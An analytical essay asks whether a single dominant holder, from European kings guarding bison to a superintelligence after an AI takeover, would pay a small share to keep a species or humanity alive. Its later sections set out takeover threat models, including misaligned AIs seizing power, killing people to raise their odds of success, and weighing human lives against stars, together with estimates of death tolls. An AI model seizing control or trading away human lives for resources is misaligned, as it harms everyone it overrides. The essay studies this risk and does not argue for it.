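Minorities can get more of what they value by trading. Forethought suggests that if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, the few who did care could still pay the others to treat them well, as long as good treatment was cheap. Forethought thinks such trades might achieve a great deal even if only one person in a million held the right moral views. Among eight billion people, that would be 8,000 possible buyers. If one person took power and was no more likely than anyone else to hold those views,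 the chance that the views were represented at all would be one in a million. The essay therefore lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good outcome through trade.

### When the holders think alike

Having many holders makes the species safer only if their preferences are independent. A million copies of one mind have the same preferences, so they count as one draw. At the low cost share, their chance of saving the species is 10%, the same as for a single agent. One mind may contain many separate preferences, each with some chance of favouring humanity, but copying it adds no new ones. If the million copies are divided equally among ten independently formed minds, there are ten draws, and the chance rises to 65%.

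Most cases fall somewhere in between. Let p be the probability that any one holder is willing to pay, and let ρ be the correlation between any two holders' willingness, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always agree. If there are N equal holders, the variance of the fraction who are willing is

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but ρ does not. So a pool with many holders is about as unpredictable as one with 1/ρ independent holders. With a correlation of 0.1, a pool of a million holders is about as unpredictable as a pool of ten independent ones.

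Holders can be correlated in this sense just because we don't know what kind of population they come from, even if they don't copy or influence each other. Suppose there is an even chance that a fifth of superintelligences would spend a millionth of their resources on humanity, and an even chance that none would. Any one of them still has a 10% chance of caring. But a million of them would save humanity only half the time at the low cost share, because in the other half none would contribute.

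The many-holder case is much weaker for superintelligences than for species. Economists can survey households to estimate how many would pay to preserve a fish species, but nobody can yet survey the AIs that might take over the world. If one company trained them all by the same method, whatever led one of them not to care would probably affect the others, so having many AIs in charge might be little better than having one. Households' preferences are also correlated, since people read the same news and grow up in the same culture, but we can check how much they disagree.

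Correlation sometimes helps the species. At the higher cost share of half a millionth, a million independent holders never save it, while a million copies of one mind save it 10% of the time.

### Holders who want the species gone

Some holders may pay for a species' extinction. Suppose that 10% of holders would spend a millionth of their wealth to save it, 2% would spend a millionth to destroy it, and 88% don't care. If opposing dollars cancel out, a large pool of holders still spends a net 80 billionths of all the wealth on saving the species. That is about 176 times the low cost share, so the species is safe. With a single holder, there is a 2% chance that the holder would pay to destroy the species, and then nobody would be spending anything to save it.

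How much those 2% matter depends on what an indifferent holder would do. An owner who doesn't care about a fish may leave its river alone. If so, the hostile 2% are the only danger, and the species survives 98% of the time under a single holder. But an indifferent holder might destroy the species in the course of doing something else, as Yudkowsky expects of a superintelligence that wants all of the Sun's light. In that case the species survives only 10% of the time, and most of the danger comes from the 88% who don't care.

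A sum of many small existence values can offset hostile preferences only if protecting a species costs about as little as destroying it, and often it costs more. Suppose that a hundred landowners share a valley with the last few wolves, that each independently has a 2% chance of hating them, and that any one of them could poison the whole pack for a few dollars. The chance that at least one landowner hates wolves is 87%. If one person owned the whole valley, it would be 2%. Many independent owners are therefore much worse for the wolves than a single one, unless a law against killing wolves can restrain all hundred. The other landowners' willingness to pay helps the wolves only if the money goes to wardens or something else that can stop the poisoner.

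Threats also become possible when more than one agent holds resources. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he might have used for his own aims, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Some harms may also take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them, according to the essay, so even a small amount of resources used to carry out threats could outweigh the benefits of a lot of successful trade. A dominant agent that cares about animals is safe from such threats, since by definition nobody can force it to hand over resources.

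## What happened when one ruler or owner decided whether a species survived?

For generations, the last members of several large European and Asian species lived on land that belonged to one ruler or family. Each of these owners could have let the species die out, and hardly anyone in the country could have overruled them. But none was a dominant agent in the full sense, because villagers poached, armies invaded and dynasties fell.

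### The aurochs of Jaktorów

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, survived longest in Poland. The dukes of Masovia, and later the Polish kings, kept the right to hunt it for themselves. They refused that right even to the greatest nobles and used it sparingly. By the sixteenth century the last herd lived in the royal forest of Jaktorów, south-west of Warsaw, where rangers guarded the animals from 1520 and put out hay in winter. There were 38 left in 1564 and 24 in 1599. The last cow died in 1627, apparently of natural causes.

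Accounts differ on the kings' part in this. Słomski (2011), in *The Ancient Aurochs*, says that Sigismund I took the herd under his special protection and had it fed all year. IFLScience's *In 1627 a Polish Forest Saw the Last Living Aurochs* says that royal commitment declined under Sigismund I and his son. Both could be right if the king's orders stayed in force while fewer people carried them out. The Crown weakened after 1572, and very few animals remained by the time a decree demanded urgent measures in 1604.

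The herd also needed land that other people wanted. Olaczek, in *Puszcza Bolimowska*, describes how people used more and more of the region's forest from the sixteenth century onwards, even though the kings were protecting the aurochs. Aurochs probably preferred open ground, where they competed with cattle for grass and could catch their diseases. European bison kept more to the woods, which farmers had less use for, and survived in the wild for almost 300 years longer. The Polish kings protected both animals, so the difference probably had more to do with other people's demand for pasture than with how much the kings cared.

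The kings' motive is hard to classify. They rarely hunted aurochs, which suggests that some may have wanted the species to survive for its own sake, which would be existence value. But they may also have valued the prestige of having an animal that only the king could kill.

### The bison of Białowieża

By the end of the eighteenth century, European bison survived only in the Caucasus and in Białowieża Forest, a Polish royal hunting ground that now lies partly in Belarus. Samojlik, Fedotova and colleagues (2019), in *Historical data on European bison management in Białowieża Primeval Forest*, reconstructed the Białowieża herd's history from Russian and Belarusian archives. The Polish Crown employed well over 300 foresters, wardens, riflemen and beaters in the forest. From 1700, forest guards were legally required to give the bison hay, and from 1783 at the latest, they counted the animals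 every winter. The herd numbered about 300.

Russia took the forest in 1795, when it and its neighbours divided up what was left of Poland, and for several years nobody protected the bison. Tsar Alexander I restored protection in 1802 and banned all hunting in the forest. According to Żabiński, a decree of 1803 required a special imperial licence for each bison shot or captured. The herd survived the change of ruler only because the tsar decided that he wanted it too.

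Later tsars wanted to shoot the bison themselves. Alexander II's hunt in 1860 killed 28 of them, and afterwards the administration began managing the forest for game instead of timber. Samojlik and colleagues calculate that the herd had grown by about 3% a year until then. Over the next 28 years it shrank by about 3% a year, enough to more than halve a herd. It grew again after the forest became the tsar's private property. The herd's growth depended mainly on how much food the bison got in winter and how many bison people shot, captured or poached. Samojlik and colleagues conclude that the managers cared only about hunting, and that the species survived because they killed relatively few animals and fed the rest.

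The bison also brought some prestige. *Żubrze eksponaty z lat 1811−1914* (Samojlik, Daszkiewicz and Fedotova, 2017) lists the bison that hunters killed or captured for museums and universities across Europe.

Other animals in the forest did badly under the same owners. Foresters persecuted wolves and lynx for most of the nineteenth century and had wiped out the brown bear by about 1878. The administration also brought in deer to shoot. By 1913 the forest held 5,500 red deer, 4,500 roe deer and more than 1,000 fallow deer, which worried some officials. The tsars' interest harmed even the bison, because generations of winter feeding left them dependent on people and kept them in forest that Samojlik and colleagues consider poor habitat.

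The Russian Empire had protected the bison of Białowieża for more than a century, but it lost control of the forest during the First World War, and a poacher killed the last wild bison there in 1919. When a rescue effort began in 1923, only about 50 captive animals were left in the world, according to *Genealogical analysis of European bison population*. They lived in zoos, on the Ascania-Nova reserve in Ukraine and in Upper Silesia, where a herd from Białowieża had been established. By the end of 2020 their descendants numbered 9,111, including 6,819 living free, according to *Demodex bialoviensis sp. nov.*, a paper on one of their parasites.

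### Père David's deer

In 1865 the French missionary Armand David came across a herd of deer unknown to Western science. *Imperial trophy or island relict* places the herd in the Imperial Hunting Park at Nanhaizi, outside Beijing. Over the following years, Europeans took some of the deer to zoos in Europe. Those deer became important because the Chinese herd was gone by the early twentieth century. *Diet composition and selection of Père David's deer* attributes the loss to war, poaching and habitat decline.

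Between 1894 and 1901 the 11th Duke of Bedford acquired the 18 Père David's deer that remained in Europe and kept them at Woburn Abbey, his estate in England. Only 11 of them bred, according to *Draft genome of the milu*, and every member of the species alive today descends from that herd. The Duke was president of the Zoological Society of London for more than thirty years. He seems to have valued the deer's existence more than hunting them, though a collection of rare animals also brings its owner prestige.

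The Duke died in 1940 and his family kept the herd. *A new Eimeria coccidian species* reports that Woburn sent 20 deer to Beijing in 1985 and 18 more in 1987, and that British zoos gave 39 to the Dafeng reserve on the Yellow Sea in 1986. China now has more than 8,000. *A Novel HURRAH Protocol*, a genetic study, reports 156 breeding sites in 23 countries by 2003, so the species no longer depends on what any one owner wants.

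### The ibex of Gran Paradiso and the lions of Gir

In the nineteenth century, overhunting reduced the Alpine ibex, a wild mountain goat, to about 100 animals, all in the Gran Paradiso mountains of north-west Italy. *Heterozygosity–fitness correlation at the major histocompatibility complex* attributes their survival to a royal hunting reserve and the national park that replaced it. King Victor Emmanuel II created the reserve in 1856 because he liked shooting ibex, and his gamekeepers kept other hunters out. His grandson gave the land to the Italian state, which made it a national park in 1922.

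State ownership didn't make the ibex safe straight away. Only about 400 were left in the park by the end of the Second World War, after years of poor management and poaching. The Alps now have around 50,000 ibex.

Ibex returned to Switzerland in defiance of the Italian king. His court refused to sell live animals to the Swiss, so from 1906 they paid poachers to smuggle young ibex across the border and bred them for release. All of the reintroduced herds descend from the Gran Paradiso colony, according to *Bronchopulmonary Nematodes in Alpine Ibex*. An owner who values being the only one to have a species has a reason to keep it in one place, even though that leaves it most at risk of extinction.

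The Asiatic lion once lived as far west as Turkey, but by the early twentieth century its last Indian refuge was the Gir forest in the princely state of Junagadh. The nawabs who ruled Junagadh restricted hunting there but reserved some lions for themselves and honoured guests to shoot. There were probably more lions around 1900 than the commonly reported figure of barely a dozen, and a low figure gave the nawab a polite reason to refuse guests who wanted to shoot one. A count in 1936 found 287 lions.

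The last nawab fled to Pakistan in 1947, and India took over the state. A 1968 count found only 177 lions, although counting methods had changed. By then the government had made Gir a sanctuary, and part of it became a national park in 1975. *Conservation Management of the Endangered Asiatic Lions in Gujarat, India* reports that the lions have since spread over nine districts and about 30,000 square kilometres. The state government counted 891 in 2025.

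### How much can these cases show?

The ibex and the lions survived in their last refuges, where governments later took over the land and kept protecting them. The bison and the deer vanished from theirs soon after an empire weakened or fell, and both species exist today only because some animals were living elsewhere. The aurochs went extinct because it had no other herd. A dominant agent that nobody could overthrow wouldn't fall as the tsars did, but a species in its care would still live in only one place unless the agent also established it elsewhere.

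These cases are weaker evidence about existence value than they first appear. The tsars and Victor Emmanuel protected animals mainly for hunting, which is a use value. A king who shoots twenty animals a year needs a herd large enough to replace them, so he has a practical reason to pay for guards and hay. Someone who merely likes knowing that bison exist doesn't have that reason. The Duke of Bedford is the clearest example of an owner who didn't need the animals for sport, and he had only 18 deer to feed.

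They are also a biased sample. Suppose a hundred species each depended on a single landowner, ten of the owners cared, and the other ninety species disappeared as people cleared the land. The ten who cared would have left records of gamekeepers, decrees and animal counts. A historian working from those records could easily conclude that powerful owners usually protect rare species, when 90% of them didn't. The bison of the Carpathians died out in the nineteenth century, and there are no annual counts for them comparable to those from Białowieża.

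So we can't use these histories to estimate how likely a sole holder is to care. They are more useful for studying what happens when one does, since that question is only about the ten. Even then, the best-known cases are probably those in which the species survived or somebody made a memorable effort to save it.

### A donor who gave the land away

Private donors still buy land on a large scale to protect it. Douglas Tompkins, who founded The North Face and co-founded the clothing company Esprit, began buying land in southern Chile in the early 1990s. He and his wife Kristine, a former chief executive of the clothing company Patagonia, spent much of their fortune on forests and grassland there. Tompkins believed that nature had value apart from its usefulness to people. He let visitors in but didn't need the land to pay for itself, so his motive was much closer to existence value than the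 tsars' was.

Many Chileans distrusted Tompkins, a foreigner who owned a strip of the country running from the sea to the Argentine border. He had always said he meant to give the land away, but he still owned much of it through his foundations when he died in a kayaking accident in December 2015.

His widow completed the transfer. In January 2018 Chile accepted about a million acres from the couple's organisation, Tompkins Conservation, and added about nine million acres of public land to create or enlarge a group of national parks. Under a 1940 treaty that Chile joined, only the legislature can change a national park's boundaries. The Tompkins family can no longer sell the donated land, but a future government could still neglect the parks or persuade the legislature to shrink them.

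Donors can also leave land to a trust or sign a conservation easement, an agreement that stops later owners from building on the land or logging it. These arrangements take the decision away from the donor's heirs, but they rely on courts to make owners comply, and no court could make a dominant agent comply.

Tompkins was also one of many people rich enough to buy the forests, so someone else might have bought them if Tompkins hadn't. The bison of Białowieża, however, depended on whoever was tsar.

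### When one member gains enough to pay alone

Unlike history, an experiment can show what the same group would have done without its powerful member. In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2009) tested how Olson's privileged groups behave in practice. They recruited 81 people at the University of Amsterdam and put them in groups of three, which stayed together for ten rounds. In each round everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot.

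In an ordinary group of three, each token in the pot paid half a token to every member. A member who put one in lost half a token, while the group gained half a token overall. In a privileged group, one randomly chosen member received one and a half tokens for every token in the pot, so she gained half a token on each one she put in, whatever the others did. The other two had the same incentives as members of an ordinary group.

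Members of some groups could also punish each other. After seeing what everyone had given, a member could spend one token to take three from someone else. The table shows the average contribution per round, out of 20 tokens.

| | Ordinary group, each member | Privileged group, the member who profits | Privileged group, each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.21 | 17.03 | 4.50 |
| Punishment allowed | 15.73 | 18.43 | 9.32 |

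Without punishment, privileged groups gave 26 tokens in total, about twice as much as ordinary groups, which gave fewer than 13. Olson would have expected roughly this. The other members of privileged groups gave about as little as people in ordinary groups. In a model where people care only about the size of the fund, they would have given less because somebody else was contributing.

The member who profited from giving kept about three of her 20 tokens on average, even though each token she kept cost her and each of the others half a token. Reuben and Riedl found that she gave less after rounds in which the others had given little. She seems to have been retaliating at her own expense. The pattern disappeared when she could punish them directly.

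Punishment worked much better in ordinary groups, where total contributions rose to about 47 tokens out of 60, than in privileged groups, where they rose only to 37. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the privileged groups had clearly lost their advantage. After being punished, members of privileged groups who had given nothing increased their contributions about half as much as similar members of ordinary groups did. Reuben and Riedl suggest that these members felt the punishment was undeserved, since the person with the most to gain was already profiting from the pot. That person also punished others with little regard for who had given least.

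When members could punish each other, the earnings of the member who was already ahead rose from 42 to 52 tokens a round, while those of each other member fell from 28.5 to 24. Olson had predicted that the weak would exploit the strong in such groups. Reuben and Riedl found that this happened only without punishment, when the other members earned more than members of ordinary groups.

The experiment has only six to eight groups in each version. Its powerful member also has a strong financial reason to pay and no control over the others' tokens, so she is much more like a large landowner among neighbours than a sole owner. But a sole owner who would profit from paying may also hold back because of how she feels about those who benefit, which a model that considers only costs and gains would not account for.

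### Encompassing interest

A ruler may also supply public goods because they make him richer. Olson developed this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary one, who settles down and takes a regular share as tax. The stationary bandit wants his victims to be productive next year, so he protects them from other bandits and may build them roads. Olson said that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory, meaning that his share of its total output is large enough for him to care how much it produces.

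Olson and Martin McGuire turned this into a model in 1996. Suppose a ruler takes a third of everything his subjects produce. A canal that costs him $1 million and raises output by $6 million brings him $2 million, so he builds it. A second canal would also cost him $1 million but would raise output by only $2 million. The country would gain $1 million overall, but the ruler would collect only about $670,000, so he doesn't build it.

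In general, let G be his spending on public goods, Y(G) what the country could produce with them, and t the tax rate. High taxes discourage work, so people actually produce only a fraction r(t) of Y(G). The ruler chooses t and G to maximise

t · r(t) · Y(G) − G.

He goes on spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of tax:

t · r(t) · Y′(G) = 1.

A ruler who takes a third of output in taxes stops spending when the last dollar adds three dollars to output. An efficient government with the same tax rate would keep spending until the last dollar added only one.

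McGuire and Olson expected a ruling majority to do better, even a selfish one, because its members also earn a living in the economy they tax. Suppose the majority earns 60% of all income, taxes everyone at 20% and keeps the revenue. It ends up with 68% of output, 48% from after-tax earnings and 20% from tax. It would therefore build the second canal, which costs $1 million and brings it $1.36 million.

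The ruler's good behaviour also depends on his expecting to stay in power long enough to benefit from it. Olson argued that an autocrat who fears losing power soon will seize whatever he can, as a roving bandit would. A secure dynasty gives a king a reason to care about his grandson's revenue, which may partly explain why subjects have often wished their kings a long life.

Under this theory, Poland's ruler had little financial reason to protect the aurochs at Jaktorów, because the herd added almost nothing to the country's output and ate grass that cattle could have used. If protecting an animal adds nothing to output or reduces it (Y′(G) ≤ 0), no tax rate gives the ruler a financial reason to protect it. Encompassing interest can lead an indifferent ruler to look after farmland, fisheries and productive subjects, but a species that nobody uses still needs someone who cares about it. A ruler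 whose income did not depend on his subjects' work would also have no financial reason to look after them.

### Do autocracies supply fewer public goods?

The economist Roger Congleton argued in 1992 that an encompassing interest can even make a ruler a worse protector of the environment. Suppose a rule against smoke would cost a country $9 million in output, and each of its million residents would pay $30 for cleaner air. Together they value the rule at $30 million, so it passes the Samuelson condition. If they share the cost equally, each loses $9 and has good reason to vote for the rule. A ruler who takes a third of output would lose $3 million in tax revenue, so he will reject the rule unless cleaner air is worth that much to him personally.

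Congleton added that autocrats tend to have shorter time horizons than voters, because they can lose power suddenly. As evidence, he found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to sign the agreements to protect the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But a government can sign a treaty for diplomatic reasons without changing what its factories do.

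In *Public Good Provision under Dictatorship and Democracy* (2009), Robert Deacon compared countries' provision of roads, schooling, safe water, sanitation and limits on lead in petrol. Dictatorships generally provided less than democracies, and the differences were often large even after he allowed for income. Most of these goods raise output, which gives a ruler with an encompassing interest a reason to provide them, but that reason apparently did not make up for having fewer people to please.

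Forests are an important exception. In *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods* (2023), Luke Sanford used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 and found that countries moving to democracy lost an extra 0.8 percentage points of their forest cover each year. Losses were also higher in years with close elections. Sanford argues that politicians who need votes let people clear public forest for farmland or timber. Voters who get the land know which politicians to credit, while the benefits of a standing forest are spread over everyone. A secure autocrat has less need to win support this way.

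Deacon and Sanford can both be right, because voting helps a public good only if people base their votes on it. Voters notice when clean water stops coming from the tap, but few would notice the loss of a distant forest, and fewer still the loss of a beetle that lived in it. Most voters probably wouldn't notice the loss of a species that depends on small existence values either, which is one reason that laws binding future politicians matter so much for the survival of such species.

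None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having a single ruler. Democracies tend to be richer and more stable, and we can't be sure that statistical adjustment removes every such difference. Countries that become democratic are often going through other upheavals, which could destroy forests too. Dictators don't have sole control either, since most have to keep generals, party officials or relatives content. A dictator may neglect his country's water supply because he is spending the money on the people who could remove him. A dominant agent would have nobody to buy off, so it might be more generous than a dictator with the same tastes, or it might keep the money.

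## Would a superintelligence have a preference large enough?

A dominant agent with a weak preference for keeping humanity alive will act on it only if the share of its resources it would devote to that aim is at least the share needed. Physics allows a rough estimate of the share needed. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how much a mind that doesn't exist yet would devote, and the guesses differ by a factor of a million or more.

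### What sparing humanity would cost

Suppose a superintelligence wants all of the Sun's energy and builds a shell of collectors around the Sun, a so-called Dyson sphere. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole. If Earth has radius r and orbits at distance d, the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on it is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

With an Earth radius of 6,400 km and a distance of 150 million km, the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, originally a Twitter thread, Yudkowsky gives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰, which he got from OpenAI's o1 model and checked only for its rough size. He uses this fraction to compare sparing Earth's sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Powering human bodies without lighting the planet would take far less, because eight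 billion people run on 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky was answering people who say the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone even if it had no interest in humans. The comparison works well against them. Arnault would not notice losing $77, but a stranger still can't expect to receive it. He also couldn't give $77 to every cause, because his fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion such gifts, and there are many more possible ways than that to spend $77.

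But the comparison doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no interest in humans. Yudkowsky himself says the analogy is narrow and that he isn't claiming Arnault has never done any good. If Arnault did feel mildly generous towards the stranger, the gift being only $77 would matter a great deal.

The lost sunlight may also be a small part of what the AI would give up by sparing people. An AI that had just taken over would still be building its industry on Earth, and the waste heat alone could eventually boil the oceans. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that sparing people would set the AI back mainly by delaying it. The AI would have to pause while it moved everybody into shelters, or do more of its building in space. Delay matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because more galaxies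 move permanently out of reach as it waits. By comparison, it would lose almost nothing by letting people keep a whole star afterwards.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's guess at the delay | Share of the AI's long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
| People and Earth's environment | Probably under a year | Probably under a billionth |
| People in shelters | Probably under a month | Probably well under a billionth |
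| People as uploads (digital copies of their brains) | About as long as for shelters | Perhaps a trillionth |

The claims in the last row are hard to reconcile. Greenblatt gave the figure of one trillionth in the essay, but said in a later comment that scanning everyone might take about as long as sheltering them. If so, uploading people would save the AI very little.

All of these shares depend on the AI being extremely patient. If an AI discounts the future at a rate of r per year, it loses about rT of all that it values when everything is delayed by T years. At 1% a year, it loses about 0.08% from a month's delay, nearly two million times Earth's share of the sunlight. To lose less than a billionth from that delay, it would need a discount rate below about one part in 80 million a year. Greenblatt accepts that an impatient AI might not wait. He adds that it would have less reason to take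 over, since most of the rewards come late, and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

An AI would give up little by sparing humanity only if it were already dominant. If it held back during the takeover, it could lose much more than it would from a delay. If killing most people raised its chance of success from 99% to 99.1%, sparing them would mean giving up a thousandth of everything it hoped to gain, which is a million times more than a billionth. Greenblatt agrees that a tiny preference wouldn't prevent such deaths.

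### Christiano's argument

Christiano made his fullest case in an online exchange with Soares. He uses "kindness" to mean the share of its resources an agent would spend helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Caring whether the actual cows get what they want counts as kindness, but enjoying how cows look doesn't, because better-looking cow-shaped objects could satisfy that taste.

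He thinks humans are kind in this sense and would collectively give weak agents much more than a millionth of their resources. People do kill cows because it helps them achieve something else, but he doubts they would do it for arbitrarily small gains.

An AI could be far less kind than that and still spare humanity. Christiano thinks nobody would have to die if an AI spent a billionth of its resources on people, though at a trillionth they might survive only as stored or uploaded minds. Soares accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way.

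Christiano argues that neither evolution nor training would remove a trillionth part of kindness from a mind, because so little kindness puts the mind at almost no disadvantage. Whether a mind has it therefore depends on accidents of how the mind formed. A mind with a great many preferences that are only loosely correlated has many chances to include a kind one. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. He found this surprisingly confident, since it means expecting AIs to be at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

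The last step is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a mind has K independent preferences of equal weight, and each has a probability q of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

If a superintelligence has a million preferences and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63%. If each has a one-in-100-million chance, it is about 1%. A single kind preference that controlled a millionth of the mind's resources could cover Earth's share of the sunlight about 2,200 times over.

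### Is one mind like a crowd?

In this picture, the different preferences within one mind protect humanity the way different households' preferences protect a rare fish. A few in favor are enough, even if most are indifferent. That would restore some of the safety humanity loses when it depends on a single agent.

However, preferences from one training process are probably much more correlated than the tastes of separate households. If a million preferences amounted to only 20 independent ones, the 63% would fall to 0.002%.

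Households also own their money, whereas a preference gets a share of a mind's resources only if the mind divides them up instead of using everything for whatever it ranks highest. In the terms used earlier, such a preference has a budget share rather than a low rate of exchange. Christiano imagines the agent as an economy of subagents, some of which are kind, and in an economy each participant has its own resources. A mind that compares all possible uses of each star on a single scale doesn't divide its resources this way, so it could have many kind preferences and never act on any of them.

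Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the same messiness. He argues that if training gives an AI a hundred strange drives, at least one of them can probably always be satisfied a little more by using more energy, which is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's energy. He and Christiano could both be right, because an AI with many drives may well have one that is insatiable and another that is kind. People's survival would then depend on how the AI resolved the conflict between the two.

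Christiano's evidence about humans also comes from a large group, in which a few enthusiasts could account for the whole millionth. He then calls humans one example of a smart mind with more than a millionth of kindness, although his estimate was for all humans together.

This may not matter much at such a low threshold. A millionth of a $60,000 income is six cents a year, and most respondents in the Elwha survey said they would pay at least a dollar. But some of them would have been thinking of fishing, and restoring a river so that people can eat the salmon isn't kindness in Christiano's sense.

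### Would a different kind of mind be kind?

Christiano anticipated the objection that humans are only one example, and perhaps an unrepresentative one, since any species could assume that its own peculiarities were common. He replied that this would be a good objection if people had noticed that they like art and concluded that AIs will like it too, because they would have chosen the question after seeing the answer. But any species, kind or not, would wonder whether a powerful AI it was about to build might kill it.

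Suppose we start by treating two theories as equally likely: half of all minds are kind, or one in a thousand is. Finding that the first mind we examine is kind moves the odds to 500 to 1 in favour of the first theory. But if only kind species asked how common kindness is, we would have found a kind one under either theory, and the odds would stay even. Christiano's reply seems right on this point. His inference also requires trained AIs and evolved animals to belong to the same population, and one human example is no evidence either way about that.

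Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence wouldn't have a large enough preference. As Christiano summarises his view, human kindness grew out of many accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for instance, and weren't clever enough to keep exact track of them or of kinship. They also lived among allies and understood others by empathising with them. Christiano's impression was that Yudkowsky might give evolved aliens a 5% chance of being kind, and AIs almost no chance.

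Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. The sum of ten independent influences of similar size varies about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single influence does. Other minds would lack some of the influences that shaped humans but would have others. AIs learn by imitating humans, and training rewards them for being kind to people, or at least for appearing kind. He thought that arguments like Yudkowsky's might lower the chance of a kind AI to 50% or somewhat less, but not to zero.

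This depends on the influences adding up. If kindness needed all ten, and another mind had a 70% chance of getting each, its chance of getting all ten would be less than 3%. Christiano says the items on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions, which is plausible, but neither of them has evidence from a second species.

Christiano did find one argument for a difference between humans and AIs compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before people were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. An AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually lose its kindness. But he doubted that kindness is a handicap in the training AIs actually get.

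Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online material for their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It. They write that the human wish to conserve nature "looks like another weird contingent drive", and an uneven one, since people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice. Metrick and Weitzman also found that American conservation spending favours large and appealing animals.

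In the *If Anyone Builds It* piece *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares take up Christiano's idea that an AI might have one preference that is kind to humans among millions of others. They doubt that AIs will pick up preferences from whatever concepts they meet in training. Humans seem to do that, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that peer pressure and our tribal ancestry explain it. They also argue that even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want could interpret this in ways that would be terrible for us. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity died the first time somebody wished for that. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

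The conservation drive arose by accident, so other minds needn't have it, but that doesn't tell us how many would. Its unevenness could even favor humans. People neglect earwigs because they find them dull, and an AI that learned from human writing might find humans more interesting than anything else. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that most AIs would prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but still expects those AIs to choose one more solar system full of computers over the humans.

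Soares also questioned whether humans are kind in the required sense. He said he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. Christiano replied that if ordinary people tried to help a creature and it hated their plan, they would do something else.

Soares began the exchange by guessing that people would simply end up dead, though he wasn't sure whether to put his confidence in that above 90%. Later he said he had shifted somewhat towards thinking that an arbitrary AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit itself. He thought Christiano's argument might support a probability of at least one in a thousand for this, but didn't know where his view would settle. His view on whether anyone would survive changed much more than his view on whether the survivors would have lives they wanted. The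 book's website still gives "Not in the way that matters" as its answer to whether AIs will care about us a little.

### Estimates of who would survive

Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also complained that Soares hadn't explained why it was nearer to 50% than to 1%. Greenblatt's autumn 2025 essay divides the risk by cause. He assumes that misaligned AIs, whose aims seriously conflict with their developers' intentions, have taken effectively all power.

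| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given (25% of people die on average) | 5% |

The figures in the last row apply if industrial growth hasn't already caused extinction. Overall, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

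The first row depends on the budget share. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If they do, he thinks there is a 15% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, after allowing for AIs that care a lot. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 85% gives about a 72% chance that people survive the AIs' industrial growth. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs may not want to grow quickly.

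But most of the 85% comes from sources other than the AI's own preferences, including the chance that someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward the AI for keeping humans alive. In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at only 35%. Elsewhere in the same discussion he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind at over 50%, so his estimate isn't settled. If we replace 85% with 35% in his calculation, the chance of surviving industrial growth falls from 72% to about 30%. His optimism therefore depends largely on there being others somewhere who want humans to survive and have something to offer the AI.

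A reader who replied on Redwood's website put the chance that AIs would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. He put the chance that they would care because of preferences left over from training at about 1%. As an example of such a preference, he imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so he expected it to slow its growth to avoid killing them.

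This AI would give up at most eight million stars to save everyone. A galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion. If the delay lost the AI even one such galaxy, it would kill everyone unless it cared over 12,000 times as much. The AI values human lives at a fixed number of stars, so the more of the universe it can reach, the less its concern protects people. Greenblatt's estimate requires concern that grows with the AI's resources.

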